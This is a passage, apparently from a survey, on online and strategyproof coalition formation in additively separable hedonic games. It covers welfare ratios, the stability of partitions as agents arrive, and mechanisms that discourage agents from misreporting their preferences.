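Flammini and colleagues showed that the best deterministic ratio without dissolution is 1/(4R), where R is again the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero absolute value. An algorithm can reach this ratio simply by pairing each newcomer with any lone agent she likes. Every pair in the best matching includes at least one agent whom the algorithm has paired, so the best matching has at most twice as many pairs as the algorithm's. Each of its pairs is worth at most R times as much as one of the algorithm's pairs, so the algorithm gets at least 1/(2R) of the best matching's value and 1/(4R) of the optimum.

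For the upper limit, as in the case of limited coalition size, many agents arrive after v and w, and each values one of them at R and the other at −R. An algorithm that has paired v with w stays at a welfare of at most 1. The optimum forms one star around v and another around w, each with a welfare close to 2R. With sums, every additional newcomer raises the optimum by R, but with averages a star's welfare never exceeds 2R, so n no longer appears in the ratio.

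If no values are negative, the problem is trivial with summed utilities but not with averaged ones, because weak members lower a coalition's average. Flammini and colleagues show that the best deterministic ratio for averages is then of order 1/(log R)², and that an algorithm forming only pairs cannot achieve it. Their algorithm sorts values into the same doubling classes as the random method for sums. A newcomer may join an agent's coalition only if the value between the two is in a higher class than every value already in the coalition, so an agent with a poor partner can still get a much better one later. Each new member raises the coalition's top class, so no coalition has many more than log₂ R members. The logarithm is squared because averaging divides the coalition's top value by its size, and each member may have missed partners worth about as much as that top value.

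### Averages with dissolution or random order

With free dissolution, the dependence on R disappears. The threshold algorithm achieves 1/(3+2√2) of the value of the best matching and therefore at least 1/(6+4√2) of the optimum, about 8.6%. Bullinger and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can do better. Their adversary makes the same rising offers as before, but sends a large group of newcomers at each step instead of a single agent. The members of a group are indifferent to one another and like the same agent, with whom they could form a star. They strongly dislike her current partner, so the algorithm can still hold only one pair of positive value. Each missed offer now adds almost twice as much to the optimum, which halves the ratio.

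For random arrival, the limit of 1/3 also applies when utilities are averaged. Bullinger and colleagues showed in 2025 that the matching algorithm from the previous section, which achieves about 1/3 of the best matching, achieves about 1/6 of the optimum. In May 2026, they presented a version that uses matchings that may split an agent between partners. It guarantees 1/3 − 1/n of the optimum, which approaches the limit as n grows.

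A game made up of many separate triangles shows why splitting helps. The three agents in a triangle value one another at 1 and are indifferent to everyone else, so each triangle has a welfare of 2 in the optimal partition. The first member to arrive finds nobody she likes, and the algorithm proposes to pair the second with the first. An ordinary matching can contain only one pair from the triangle, so the third member receives a proposal with probability 2/3. In large games each proposal succeeds about a third of the time, so the triangle yields (1 + 2/3)/3 = 5/9 on average, or 5/18 of the optimum. If the matching can split each member equally between the other two, the third member always receives a proposal, and the triangle yields 2/3, a third of the optimum.

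The same reasoning works for a coalition of any size c in the optimal partition. If the average value between its members is v, its welfare is (c−1)·v. When each member after the first arrives, others from the coalition are already present. A matching could split each member present equally among the others, so the best split matching gives the newcomer a proposal worth at least v on average. Together, the c − 1 proposals are worth at least the coalition's welfare, and about a third of them succeed. Values between different optimal coalitions do not weaken this result, because raising a value never lowers the algorithm's expected welfare.

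Nobody has yet worked out what an algorithm can guarantee when agents arrive in random order and the algorithm can also dissolve coalitions. Bullinger and colleagues point out that the games that are hard for one of these models, random arrival or dissolution, are not hard for the other. For instance, the threshold algorithm finds the optimum in the stars and double stars used to prove the 1/3 limit, whatever the order of arrival.

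The table gives the ratios for total welfare when agents arrive one at a time. Ratios in the column for pairs are relative to the best matching, and those in the other two columns are relative to the best partition. A single entry means that the best guarantee and the upper limit agree, at least in order of magnitude or for large n. The limits for the worst arrival order apply to deterministic algorithms.

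| Setting | Pairs only | Coalitions, values added | Coalitions, values averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst order | 1/(2R) | 1/(R(n−2)), or 1/(n−1) if that is smaller | 1/(4R) |
| Worst order, no negative values | 1/(2R) | 1 | order 1/(log R)² |
| Worst order, all values 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Worst order, at most α members | – | 1/(2R(α−1)) | order 1/R |
| Worst order, at most k coalitions | – | 0 | 0 |
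| Random order, n unknown | 1/3 | at least order 1/n, at most 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Random order, greedy | order 1/n² | order 1/n² | at most order 1/n² |
| Worst order, free dissolution | 1/(3+2√2) | at least 1/((3+2√2)n), at most 12/n | 1/(6+4√2) |
| Worst order, free dissolution, greedy | 2/n | order 1/n² | at most 2/n |

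## Can a partition be kept stable as agents arrive?

A company that places new employees one at a time may care more about whether anyone will want to change teams than about total welfare. Bullinger and Romen study this kind of stability in *Stability in Online Coalition Formation*. As in the basic online model, an adversary chooses the game and the order of arrival, and every placement is final.

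### Measuring success

Bullinger and Romen judge an algorithm by the probability that its final partition is stable, in the worst game and the worst order of arrival. They use a probability because a partition is either stable or not, so its stability can't be measured as a fraction of an optimum. The probability comes from the algorithm's random choices, so a deterministic algorithm has a guarantee of either 1 or 0. The measure covers only games that have a stable partition, because in other games even an algorithm that knew everything in advance would fail.

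An algorithm with a guarantee of 1 must keep the partition stable after every arrival, because it does not know when arrivals will stop. If the partition were unstable after the seventh arrival, the algorithm would fail in the game that ends with the seventh agent. Such an algorithm suits a company that expects to keep hiring indefinitely.

The measure counts a partition as a failure if even one agent out of 3,000 has a profitable move that nobody vetoes.

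### The pairing rule

The first positive result concerns symmetric games with two values, x for a friend and −y for an enemy, where y is at least x. This includes symmetric friends-and-enemies games, where x and y are both 1, and symmetric aversion-to-enemies games, where y is n. An algorithm can keep the partition contractually Nash stable by treating each newcomer as follows:

1. If she has a friend who is alone, she joins that friend.
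2. If all her friends have company, she joins any coalition that contains one of them.
3. If she has no friends among those present, she stays alone.

The proof rests on two facts that remain true after every arrival:

- Every agent who has company has a friend in her coalition.
- No two lone agents are friends, and a lone agent has at most one friend in any larger coalition.

Together they imply stability. An agent who is not alone cannot leave her coalition, because her friend there would lose x and veto the move. A lone agent would gain nothing by joining another lone agent. In a larger coalition she would have at most one friend and at least one enemy, so her utility would be at most x − y, which is not positive.

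It remains to check that an arrival preserves both facts.

- Suppose the newcomer joins a lone friend. Each of the two now has a friend with her. Every other lone agent is an enemy of that friend, since both were alone before, so she has at most one friend in the new pair.
- Suppose the newcomer joins a larger coalition. She has a friend there. None of her friends is alone, so she is an enemy of every lone agent, and no lone agent gains a friend in that coalition.
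- Suppose the newcomer stays alone. She has no friends, so nothing changes for anyone.

Without the preference for lone friends in step 1, the partition could become unstable. Suppose that in a friends-and-enemies game, agents 1 and 2 are friends who share a coalition, and agent 3 is alone and an enemy of both. Three newcomers then arrive, each a friend of 1 and 3. If they all joined 1 and 2, agent 3 would want to join too, since she would have three friends and two enemies there, and nobody could stop her. The rule avoids this by sending the first newcomer to agent 3.

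The condition that y is at least x matters only for the lone agents. Without it, a lone agent may want to join a coalition to be with one valuable friend, but an enemy in that coalition would veto her entry. The pairing rule therefore produces a contractually individually stable partition in every strict symmetric game.

Agents may still be unhappy with the result. Consider a friends-and-enemies game in which two hosts, who are friends, arrive first. Four guests follow. Two are friends with only the first host, two are friends with only the second, and all other pairs are enemies. Each guest joins the coalition that contains her host, so all six end up together. Every guest then has one friend and four enemies, for a utility of −3, and only her host's veto keeps her from leaving. Total welfare is −10. Splitting them into two coalitions, each with one host and her two guests, would raise each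 host's utility from 1 to 2 and each guest's from −3 to 0. The six-agent coalition is therefore neither Pareto-optimal nor individually stable, and it is outside the core.

### Online serial dictatorship

The second positive result gives a Pareto-optimal partition in every strict game, whether or not it is symmetric. The first member of each coalition is its leader. The algorithm places each arriving agent in the coalition of the most senior leader who assigns her a positive value. If no leader does, she starts a new coalition.

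The three employees from the first section play a strict game, so the rule applies to them. If Ines arrives first, she takes Jonas and turns Mara away. If Jonas arrives first, he takes both of the others. If Mara arrives first, she takes Jonas and turns Ines away. The three resulting partitions are exactly the game's Pareto-optimal partitions.

To prove Pareto optimality in general, suppose that some partition makes nobody worse off than the one the rule has produced.

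1. The first leader has everyone she likes and nobody she dislikes. No value is 0, so every other coalition would be strictly worse for her. She must therefore be in exactly the same coalition in both partitions.
2. Set that coalition aside. The first leader turned away all the remaining agents, so the rule treated them just as it would have if her coalition had never existed.
3. The second leader therefore has everyone she likes among the remaining agents and nobody she dislikes. She too must be in the same coalition in both partitions.
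4. Repeating the argument for each leader in turn shows that the two partitions are identical.

Any other partition makes somebody worse off, so the rule's partition is Pareto optimal and therefore contractually individually stable. Bullinger and Romen note that the rule is also strategyproof.

The proof depends on additive separability. A leader can decide about a newcomer immediately because the newcomer's value to her does not depend on who arrives later.

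Other researchers had already used serial dictatorship to reach Pareto optimality in games where all values are known in advance and in the division of goods. Aleksandrov and Walsh (2020), in *Strategy-proofness, Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency in Online Fair Division with Additive Utilities*, study items that arrive one at a time, such as donations that a food bank must pass on to charities promptly. Their version fixes an order of the recipients and gives each item to the first recipient in that order who wants it. If there are two items and two recipients who each want both, the first recipient gets both items, which is Pareto-optimal but unfair.

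With coalitions, the leaders' choices can also hurt the people they choose. Suppose that in a friends-and-enemies game, a arrives first, followed by four agents who are friends of a and enemies of one another. Agent c arrives last and is a friend of those four and an enemy of a. The rule puts the four with a, where each of them has one friend and three enemies, for a utility of −2. Each would rather be alone, so the partition is not individually stable and not in the core. Agent c is alone and would gain 4 − 1 = 3 by joining the others. No one can block her from leaving, so the partition is not contractually Nash stable either. Total welfare is −4, whereas putting a and c in separate pairs, each with one of the four, would give 4.

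Both rules can therefore end with negative welfare in games where positive welfare is possible, and neither guarantees any fraction of the optimum.

### When one friend outweighs an enemy

The pairing rule does not guarantee contractual Nash stability under appreciation of friends, because a lone agent will accept enemies in order to join one friend. No other deterministic algorithm guarantees it either, as a game with three agents shows. Two enemies, a and b, arrive first. The third agent, c, is either a friend of both or an enemy of both, and a friend is worth 3.

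| | c is an enemy of both | c is a friend of both |
|---|---|---|
| **a and b are together** | unstable: a has only enemies and leaves | stable if c joins them |
| **a and b are apart** | stable if c stays alone | unstable: c can join only one of them, and the other wants to follow |

In the bottom right case, suppose that c joins a. Agent b would get 3 − 1 = 2 by joining them, and nobody can veto her departure because she is alone. If c stays alone, both a and b want to join c. The algorithm has to decide about a and b before the column is revealed, and each choice is wrong in one of the columns.

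An algorithm that decides by coin toss would succeed in this game half of the time. To defeat randomized algorithms, the adversary sends k groups of three agents, one group after another. For each group, it tosses a separate coin to decide whether the third agent is a friend or an enemy of the first two. Agents from different groups are enemies. A friend is worth 3k, the total number of agents, so one friend still outweighs all possible enemies.

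The partition is stable only if the algorithm has placed the first two agents correctly in every group. If the third agent of a group is a friend of the first two, they have no other friends and will join her wherever she is. If she is their enemy, nobody in the group has any friends, so all three must be alone. Any deterministic algorithm places the first two agents of a group wrongly with probability at least 1/2, so it succeeds in all k groups with probability at most 1/2^k.

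The same limit applies to randomized algorithms, by Yao's principle. A randomized algorithm can toss all its coins before the first agent arrives, which amounts to picking a deterministic algorithm at random. Every deterministic algorithm succeeds on the random game with probability at most 1/2^k, so the randomized algorithm does too. Its success probability is an average over the games that the adversary's coin tosses could produce, so the adversary can choose one of those games on which the algorithm succeeds with probability at most 1/2^k.

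With 30 agents, the probability of success is at most 1 in 1,024. The adversary can make k arbitrarily large, so no algorithm can guarantee any fixed positive probability of success.

### When agents are indifferent

Online serial dictatorship needs strict preferences, as the four-agent example shows. Its values are ab = 1, ac = ad = 3, bc = bd = −3 and cd = 0. If the agents arrive in the order c, d, a, b, then c takes a but not d, to whom she is indifferent. Agent b ends up alone because both c and d dislike her. The result is {a,c}, {b}, {d}, from which d can join a and c without harming anyone. Had c also taken d, the result would have been the optimal partition.

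Leaders cannot solve the problem by accepting everyone they do not dislike. Suppose agents a and b arrive first and are indifferent to each other. Agent c is a friend of a and either a friend or an enemy of b. A friend counts as 1 and an enemy as −1.

- Suppose a and b are together and c is an enemy of b. If c stays alone, a leaves b for c, which b does not mind. If c joins them, b leaves to be alone, which a does not mind and c welcomes.
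- Suppose a and b are apart and c is a friend of both. If c joins one of them, the other gains by following her, and nobody objects. If c stays alone, either of the others can join her.

In both cases, an agent has a profitable move that harms nobody, so the partition is not even contractually individually stable. The adversary can again send k such groups, now with agents who are indifferent to members of other groups. Outsiders then have no reason to veto any move, and the probability of success is again at most 1/2^k.

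Nash stability, individual stability, contractual Nash stability and Pareto optimality all imply contractual individual stability, so none of them has a positive guarantee when values can be 1, 0 or −1. Every game has a Pareto-optimal partition, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds a contractually individually stable one when all values are known in advance. The online algorithm fails only because it does not know about later arrivals.

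Indifference does not cause this problem in Aleksandrov and Walsh's setting, because an item the first recipient does not want can go to the next one, and no later arrival will give anyone a reason to regret that. In coalition formation, however, an agent to whom a leader is indifferent has preferences of her own, and the right place for her may depend on who arrives next.

### Individual and Nash stability

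Individual stability has a guarantee of 0 in all the classes considered here, whatever the relative weight of friends and enemies. The difficulty appears in a small symmetric game where agents 1 and 2 are enemies and arrive first. The algorithm must keep them apart in case they never find a friend. Agent 3 arrives next and is a friend of both. Agent 4 arrives last and is a friend of 3 and of only one of the first two.

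Suppose that 4 is a friend of 2. The partition {1}, {2,3,4} is then individually stable, because 2, 3 and 4 are all friends and 1 cannot get past her enemies. With 1 and 2 apart, no other partition is. To reach it, the algorithm must have put 3 with 2 before 4 arrived. If it has put 3 with 1 instead, every place for 4 leaves somebody with a permitted move:

- If 4 joins 2, agent 3 leaves 1 to join them, and both welcome her.
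- If 4 joins 1 and 3, she would rather be with 2, who welcomes her.
- If 4 stays alone, 2 joins her.

If agent 4 had been a friend of agent 1, pairing agent 3 with agent 2 would have been the mistake, but the two cases look the same until agent 4 arrives.

Bullinger and Romen enlarge this game so that the algorithm must find the right friend among k candidates. First, k² mutual enemies arrive, followed by an agent b who is a friend of k of them, chosen at random. The last agent, c, is a friend of b and of one random member of these k. They cannot use separate copies as before, because the algorithm could then put all agents in one coalition, which is individually stable if everyone has a friend and a friend outweighs many enemies.

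If the algorithm has kept the first k² agents apart, it must pair b with the one friend whom c will like, which it does with probability 1/k. If it has instead grouped some of them, the grouping helps only if b likes every member, because anyone she dislikes has only enemies and leaves. For a given group of two or more, the chance of this is less than 1/k. With k = 10, the game has 102 agents and no algorithm succeeds more than 10% of the time. As k grows, the probability of success that an algorithm can guarantee tends to 0.

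Nash stability implies individual stability, so its guarantee is 0 too. All these games are symmetric and therefore have a Nash-stable partition.

### The core

A similar guessing problem prevents an online algorithm from reliably reaching the core. In a friends-and-enemies game, let k mutual enemies arrive first, followed by b, who is a friend of them all. Two more agents then arrive, who are friends of each other, of b and of the same single agent a among the first k. The only partition in the core puts these two together with a and b and leaves everyone else alone. To reach it, the algorithm must pair b with a before the last two agents arrive, when the first k are still indistinguishable, so it succeeds with probability at most 1/k.

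The same construction works for any fixed values x and −y if more than x/y agents arrive after b. Under appreciation of friends, x/y equals the total number of agents, so the number arriving after b can never exceed it. Bullinger and Romen use a different game for this class. First k mutual enemies arrive, then b, who is a friend of three of them chosen at random. If b ends up with only one of the three, she and the other two break away together. In a core partition, b must therefore be with at least two of her three friends, and those two must already have been together when she arrived. The algorithm must have put them together when they had no friends and nothing distinguished them from the others. It succeeds with probability at most 6/(k(k−1)), which is 1/15 for k = 10.

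All of these games have a partition in the strict core, so the results rule out a positive guarantee for either the core or the strict core.

When the whole game is known, the strongly connected components of the friendship graph form a partition in the strict core under appreciation of friends. When agents arrive online, a newcomer with friends in several components joins those components into one, but the algorithm cannot merge the corresponding coalitions.

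### Which kinds of stability an algorithm can maintain

Every entry in the table is either "yes", meaning that a deterministic algorithm always succeeds, or "no", meaning that every algorithm, randomized or not, has a guarantee of 0.

| | All strict games | Values 1, 0 and −1 | Friends and enemies | Appreciation of friends | Aversion to enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash stable | no | no | no | no | no |
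| Individually stable | no | no | no | no | no |
| Contractually Nash stable | no | no | yes, if symmetric | no | yes, if symmetric |
| Contractually individually stable | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| In the core | no | no | no | no | no |
| In the strict core | no | no | no | no | no |
| Pareto-optimal | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Every "no" holds even for symmetric games. Symmetry guarantees that a Nash-stable partition exists, but it does not help an online algorithm find one.

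The contractual notions are easier to maintain than individual stability because one friend in an agent's own coalition is enough to keep her there. Online coalitions only grow, so later arrivals never remove that friend. Under individual stability, an agent stays only if every coalition she would prefer contains somebody who refuses her, and each newcomer can make another coalition more attractive. Frank and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar contrast in games where agents change their values.

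Contractual stability can then fail only because of agents with no friend in their coalition to block them from leaving. Under the pairing rule, these are the lone agents. For contractual Nash stability, their own dislike of enemies must keep them out of other coalitions, which works under aversion to enemies but not under appreciation of friends. For contractual individual stability, an enemy's veto is enough to keep them out, so the relative size of the values no longer matters. If values can be 0, a coalition may contain no enemy to deter a lone agent from joining or to veto her entry.

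Pareto optimality is possible in strict games because some agent always has a fixed opinion about the newcomer, and the algorithm can follow that opinion without looking ahead. This approach does not extend to stability because it ignores what the other members want.

### If the algorithm may move agents later

Some of the impossibility results depend on the rule that placements are final. If lone agents may instead join any coalition that gives them positive utility after each arrival, contractual Nash stability can be maintained in every symmetric game, even with values of 0 or under appreciation of friends. This takes at most n moves in total, because an agent who joins a coalition has a friend there who vetoes her departure. For example, in the three-agent game where c is a friend of both a and b, c joins a, and then b joins them.

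Frank and colleagues study a fixed set of agents whose values change, and a manager who may move anyone after each change. In strict symmetric games where one pair changes its mutual value at a time, three moves are always enough to restore contractual individual stability. Contractual Nash stability needs at most four moves per change on average over a long sequence, but for individual and Nash stability the average can be as high as n/2.

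Their example for the high average has two leaders with equal numbers of followers, so with 20 agents each leader has nine. A follower and her own leader value each other at 20, while a follower and anyone else value each other at 1. The leaders value each other at either −400 or 400. At −400, the only individually stable partition is two groups of ten, because no follower would give up her own leader for the 18 others. At 400, the only individually stable partition puts everyone together. Each time the leaders switch between these two values, ten agents have to move.

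The example depends on large values. If all values are 1, 0 or −1 and the game is symmetric, an average of two moves per change is enough for all four notions of stability against single agents. Every profitable move raises the total weight inside coalitions by at least 1, and a change in one pair's value lowers that total by at most 2.

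## Can agents be led to report their preferences truthfully?

The algorithms so far take the agents' values as given. In practice a manager often has to ask for them, and an agent may lie if that gets her into a better team. In this section all agents are present from the start, each agent alone knows her values, and the manager can neither pay nor charge anyone.

In the four-agent example, ab = 1, ac = ad = 3, bc = bd = −3 and cd = 0. Suppose the manager asks for everyone's values and picks the partition with the highest reported welfare. If all four are honest, the manager picks {a,c,d}, {b}, and b gets 0. If b instead reports 100 for a and −100 for c and d, the pair {a,b} has a reported welfare of 101, and adding either c or d would lower it by 97, so the manager puts a and b together without the others. Agent b's true utility rises to 1, while true welfare falls from 12 to 2. Smaller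 exaggerations also work, such as 12 for a and −4 for c and d.

A mechanism is a rule that chooses a partition based on the reported values. It is strategyproof if no agent ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. Such mechanisms are easy to find if welfare doesn't matter, since the manager can ignore the reports and put each agent in its own coalition. It is harder to find one that also achieves a good share of the maximum welfare.

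Flammini, Monaco and Zhang (2017), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Fractional Hedonic Games*, consider only mechanisms whose welfare is never negative, or never negative on average if the mechanism makes random choices. They call such mechanisms acceptable. This requirement excludes, for example, putting everyone together regardless of the reports.

### Exaggerated dislikes rule out any general guarantee

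If values can be any numbers, no acceptable strategyproof mechanism guarantees a positive fraction of the optimum. A two-agent example shows why. Agent 1 values agent 2 at 0.9.

- If agent 2 values agent 1 at −1, putting them together gives a welfare of −0.1. An acceptable mechanism must keep them apart with certainty.
- If agent 2 values agent 1 at −0.1, putting them together gives 0.8. But agent 2 would rather be alone, and she can make sure of it by reporting −1. A strategyproof mechanism must therefore keep them apart here too, and it secures 0 out of 0.8.

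This argument relies on a game whose optimum is 0, where a mechanism must avoid even a small risk of a loss. Flammini and colleagues show that the result doesn't depend on the optimum being 0. They add an agent 3 who values agent 2 at a small positive number ε, and they set all values not mentioned to 0.

1. Suppose agent 2 values agent 1 at −1. The optimum is now ε, from putting 2 and 3 together. If the mechanism puts 1 and 2 together with probability p, its expected welfare is at most ε − 0.1p. This is positive only if p is less than 10ε.
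2. Suppose agent 2 values agent 1 at −ε, and let q be the probability that the mechanism puts them together. Agent 2 cares only about avoiding agent 1, so she would report −1 if q were greater than p. Hence q is also less than 10ε.
3. In this second game, putting all three together gives 0.9. The mechanism's expected welfare is at most 0.9q + (1−q)ε, which is less than 10ε.

The mechanism therefore achieves less than 10ε/0.9 of the optimum, which is about 1.1% for ε = 0.001 and tends to 0 as ε does. The proof uses only values between −1 and 1, so limiting the size of the values doesn't help. The difficulty arises because the manager has to respect a strong dislike to avoid a loss, and an agent with a mild dislike can report a strong one.

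### Values that are never negative

If no values are negative, as when every value is 0 or 1, the manager can put everyone in one coalition. This maximizes welfare, and it is strategyproof because the outcome doesn't depend on the reports.

Lies matter again if agents average their values over their coalition, since each then wants a small group of people she likes. Suppose that an even number n of agents sit in a ring and each likes only the next one. Odd-numbered agents value their neighbour at a small α, and even-numbered agents at far less. Splitting the ring into pairs gives a welfare of about nα/4, while a single coalition gives about α/2. But any partition into several coalitions separates some agent from the one she likes. She can then report a value of 1 for that neighbour, which makes all other values negligible, so a mechanism with a decent guarantee has to put the two together.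 To remove this incentive to lie, the mechanism must put everyone in one coalition from the start, so no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than 2/n of the optimum. If all values are 0 or 1, the limit is 5/6, and a maximum-weight matching with a fixed rule for ties is strategyproof and guarantees 1/2.

### Likes, dislikes and indifference

When values are limited to −1, 0 and 1, an agent cannot exaggerate how strongly she likes or dislikes someone, but she can still report a dislike where she is indifferent. In one example, the agents are a star s, a companion f and n − 2 admirers. Each admirer values s at 1 and everyone else at 0. The companion f values s at 0 and each admirer at −1.

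- If s values f at 1 and the admirers at −1, no coalition except {s,f} has positive welfare. Any mechanism that secures a positive fraction must form it.
- If s values f at 1 and the admirers at 0, the best partition puts s with all the admirers and leaves f alone, for a welfare of n − 2. But s then gets 0, and she could get 1 by reporting that she dislikes the admirers. A strategyproof mechanism must therefore put s with f, and welfare is then 1 whoever joins them.

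Therefore, no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than 1/(n−2) of the optimum. A randomized mechanism can instead put s with f about half of the time in both games. With 20 agents, this pair of games limits it to 18/35 of the optimum, and this limit approaches 1/2 as the number of agents grows.

To secure at least some welfare, Flammini and colleagues propose a mechanism that forms at most one pair. It goes through the agents in a fixed order. For each agent i, it looks for an agent j whom i likes and who doesn't dislike i. It pairs them if j likes i, if j came earlier in the order, or if j is a "sink", meaning that everyone j likes dislikes j. It stops once it has formed a pair and leaves all other agents on their own.

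The conditions on j are needed because an agent who is indifferent to i might reject i in the hope of a better partner. If j came earlier, she has already had her turn, and if she is a sink, nobody she likes would accept her. However, the mechanism yields low welfare. A single pair has a welfare of at most 2, while the optimum is n(n−1) if all agents like one another, so the mechanism achieves only a fraction of order 1/n² of the optimum.

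However, the mechanism isn't strategyproof, because an agent can change whether another agent counts as a sink by misreporting her preferences. Suppose that agent 1 likes 3, 3 likes 2, and 2 likes 1 but dislikes 3, and that they are otherwise indifferent. Agent 3 is a sink because the only agent she likes dislikes her, so the mechanism pairs 1 with 3 and agent 2 gets 0. If agent 2 reports that she is indifferent to 3, agent 3 is no longer a sink. The mechanism then pairs agent 1 with agent 2 instead, which gives agent 2 a utility of 1. The extended version in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (Flammini, Kodric and colleagues, 2021) forms several pairs but keeps the same test, so the same lie works there.

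No other deterministic rule that forms only pairs achieves this. Suppose that agent 1 likes agent 2, 2 likes 3 and 3 likes 1, that the agents are otherwise indifferent, and that a rule pairs 1 with 2.

1. Change the game so that 1 dislikes 3. Agent 1 could still get agent 2 by reporting indifference to 3, so a strategyproof rule must pair 1 with 2 here as well.
2. Agent 2 gets 0 from this pair. If she reports that she dislikes 1, the only pair with positive reported welfare is {2,3}. A rule that always secures a positive fraction must form it, and agent 2 gains 1 by lying.

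The original game is symmetric among the three agents, so the same argument rules out the other two pairs. A deterministic strategyproof mechanism with any positive guarantee would therefore have to put all three together. Neither article contains such a mechanism, so their deterministic guarantee for these values remains unproven.

Random choices avoid the problem. Flammini and colleagues obtain a fraction of order 1/n with a mechanism that imitates a randomly chosen matching. In a simple version of this idea, the manager randomly divides the agents into pairs, then keeps each pair in which at least one member likes the other and neither objects. An agent's report doesn't affect whom she might be paired with and only helps decide whether the pair stays together, so she has no reason to lie.

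For even n, any two agents meet with probability 1/(n−1), so the mechanism achieves at least 1/(n−1) of the optimal welfare on average. The veto does not reduce welfare here, because the loss to an agent who dislikes their partner is always at least as large as the partner's gain. With general values, the veto would also break up pairs with values such as 0.9 and −0.1, even though their combined welfare is positive.

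### Games of friends and enemies

*Strategyproof Mechanisms for Friends and Enemies Games* (Flammini, Kodric and Varricchio, 2020) gives better mechanisms for the two lopsided classes. Under appreciation of friends, a friend is worth n and an enemy −1. The manager draws an arrow from each agent to everyone she reports as a friend, then puts two agents in the same group whenever a chain of arrows links them, whichever way the arrows point. These groups are called weakly connected components.

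This mechanism is strategyproof because agent i does best by naming her true friends. The other agents' arrows tie them into groups that stay together whatever she reports, and any group with a member who likes her is already tied to her. Her own report can only attach further groups. One friend outweighs all possible enemies, so she wants to attach every group that contains a friend and no other groups. Naming her true friends attaches exactly those groups.

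A component with m members contains at least m − 1 arrows. If it contains f arrows, its welfare is

(n+1)·f − m(m−1) ≥ (n+1−m)·f.

Since m is at most n, each arrow contributes at least 1. No partition can gain more than n per arrow, so the mechanism achieves at least 1/n of the optimum. It achieves a much larger share when there are many friendships, and more than half once there are 2(n−2).

The mechanism does badly when many agents like one agent who likes nobody. If 19 agents all consider the same twentieth agent their only friend, the mechanism puts all 20 together, which gives a welfare of 19. Grouping the twentieth agent with ten of the others and putting each of the remaining nine in a coalition of their own would give 100.

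Flammini and colleagues improve on this by tossing a coin for each agent to split the agents into two groups, then forming the weakly connected components within each group. The coin tosses don't depend on the reports, so the mechanism is still strategyproof. An arrow stays within one group with probability 1/2, and a group that contains both its ends has n/2 + 1 members on average. By the inequality above, such an arrow contributes at least n/2 on average. The expected welfare is therefore at least n/4 per arrow, a quarter of the optimum. With one popular agent and 19 admirers, the expected welfare is 95, compared with an optimum of 100.

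Flammini and colleagues also prove that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than 1/2 under appreciation of friends. The best deterministic guarantee is between 1/n and 1/2, but its exact value is unknown.

Under aversion to enemies, a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −n. The manager can go through the agents in a fixed order and pair each free agent with the first free mutual friend. An agent who ends up alone can't gain by lying, because hiding a friendship only loses her a possible partner and inventing one may pair her with an enemy. An agent with a partner can't gain either, because a pair can give her at most one friend and she already has one.

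Flammini and colleagues show that these pairs guarantee at least 1/((1+√2)n) of the optimum. The matching lemma gives a slightly better bound of 1/(2n), because a best matching achieves at least 1/n of the optimum, greedy pairing yields at least half as many pairs as possible, and all mutual friendships are worth the same. Fast algorithms can't do much better even when agents are honest, so the obstacle to a much better guarantee is computing time rather than lying. The same mechanism and the 1/(2n) bound also work in friends-and-enemies games with values 1 and −1, which don't allow the indifference that causes the trouble described above.

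### Truthfulness together with the core

In both lopsided classes, a manager can get stability and truthfulness together. According to Flammini and colleagues, Dimitrov and Sung found strategyproof mechanisms for these classes in 2004. The mechanisms are the same two constructions used earlier to prove that core partitions exist.

Under appreciation of friends, the mechanism draws an arrow from each agent to every friend she reports, and makes each strongly connected component a coalition. If an agent has a friend outside her component, no chain of arrows leads from that friend back to her, and she can't create one because it would consist of other agents' arrows. She also can't get rid of enemies without losing a friend, because if all her friends in the component stay with her, so does everyone they link her to.

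The mechanism also prevents any group from misreporting in a way that benefits all its members. It is the only strategyproof mechanism under appreciation of friends that always returns a partition in the core. But it does not guarantee any positive welfare. If 19 agents like a twentieth who likes nobody, no two agents can reach each other, so the mechanism leaves everyone alone and welfare is 0, while the maximum is 100.

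Under aversion to enemies, the mechanism repeatedly takes a largest clique of mutual friends, breaking ties by a fixed order. It is truthful because an agent who hides friendships can only end up in a clique of the same size or smaller, and inventing friendships can only add enemies to her coalition. According to Flammini and colleagues, the mechanism guarantees a constant fraction of the optimal welfare, but no more than 1/2. For example, suppose that 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 4 are mutual friends, and all other pairs are enemies. The mechanism may take {1,2} first and leave 3 and 4 alone, for a welfare of 2, while {1,3}, {2,4} gives 4. The mechanism also produces a core partition, but finding largest cliques is NP-hard.

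### Ruling out only the obvious lies

A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report. In 2020 the economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a weaker requirement, non-obvious manipulability. It concerns only the best and the worst coalition that each possible report could bring an agent, judged by her true values. A mechanism meets the requirement if no lie gives her a better best case or a better worst case than the truth does. She may still gain from a lie when the others report particular values.

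Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio (2026) prove in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* that if values can be any numbers, every mechanism that maximizes reported welfare meets this requirement. For any report by agent i and any coalition C containing her, the other agents can report values that put her in C. They make the two values that each pair of agents in C report for each other add up to 1, and they make the values of every other pair add up to a large negative number. When a pair includes i, the other agent chooses a value that offsets hers. She can therefore end up in any of these coalitions whatever she reports, so lying changes neither her best case nor her worst.

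In the four-agent example, b's best coalition is {a,b}, where she gets 1, and her worst is {b,c,d}, where she gets −6. Both remain possible whether she reports her true values or 100 and −100, so her lie doesn't count as obvious, even though she gains from it when the others report their true values.

Under this weaker requirement, the manager can aim for the optimum, whereas strategyproofness allowed no guarantee. Finding the optimum is NP-hard, but the argument about offsetting reports applies to any mechanism that depends only on the sum of each pair's two values. One such mechanism is maximum-weight matching, which takes polynomial time and achieves at least 1/n of the optimum, nearly the best any fast algorithm can guarantee.

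### Where obvious lies remain

Limiting the size of the values can create obvious lies, because the other agents can no longer offset every report. Suppose there are two agents and values must lie between −1 and 1. If the first agent reports 1 and the second reports −1, the reports add up to 0, so both partitions maximize welfare.

- If the mechanism puts them together, the first agent can guarantee herself company by reporting 1. If her true value is 0.5, this raises her worst case from 0 to 0.5.
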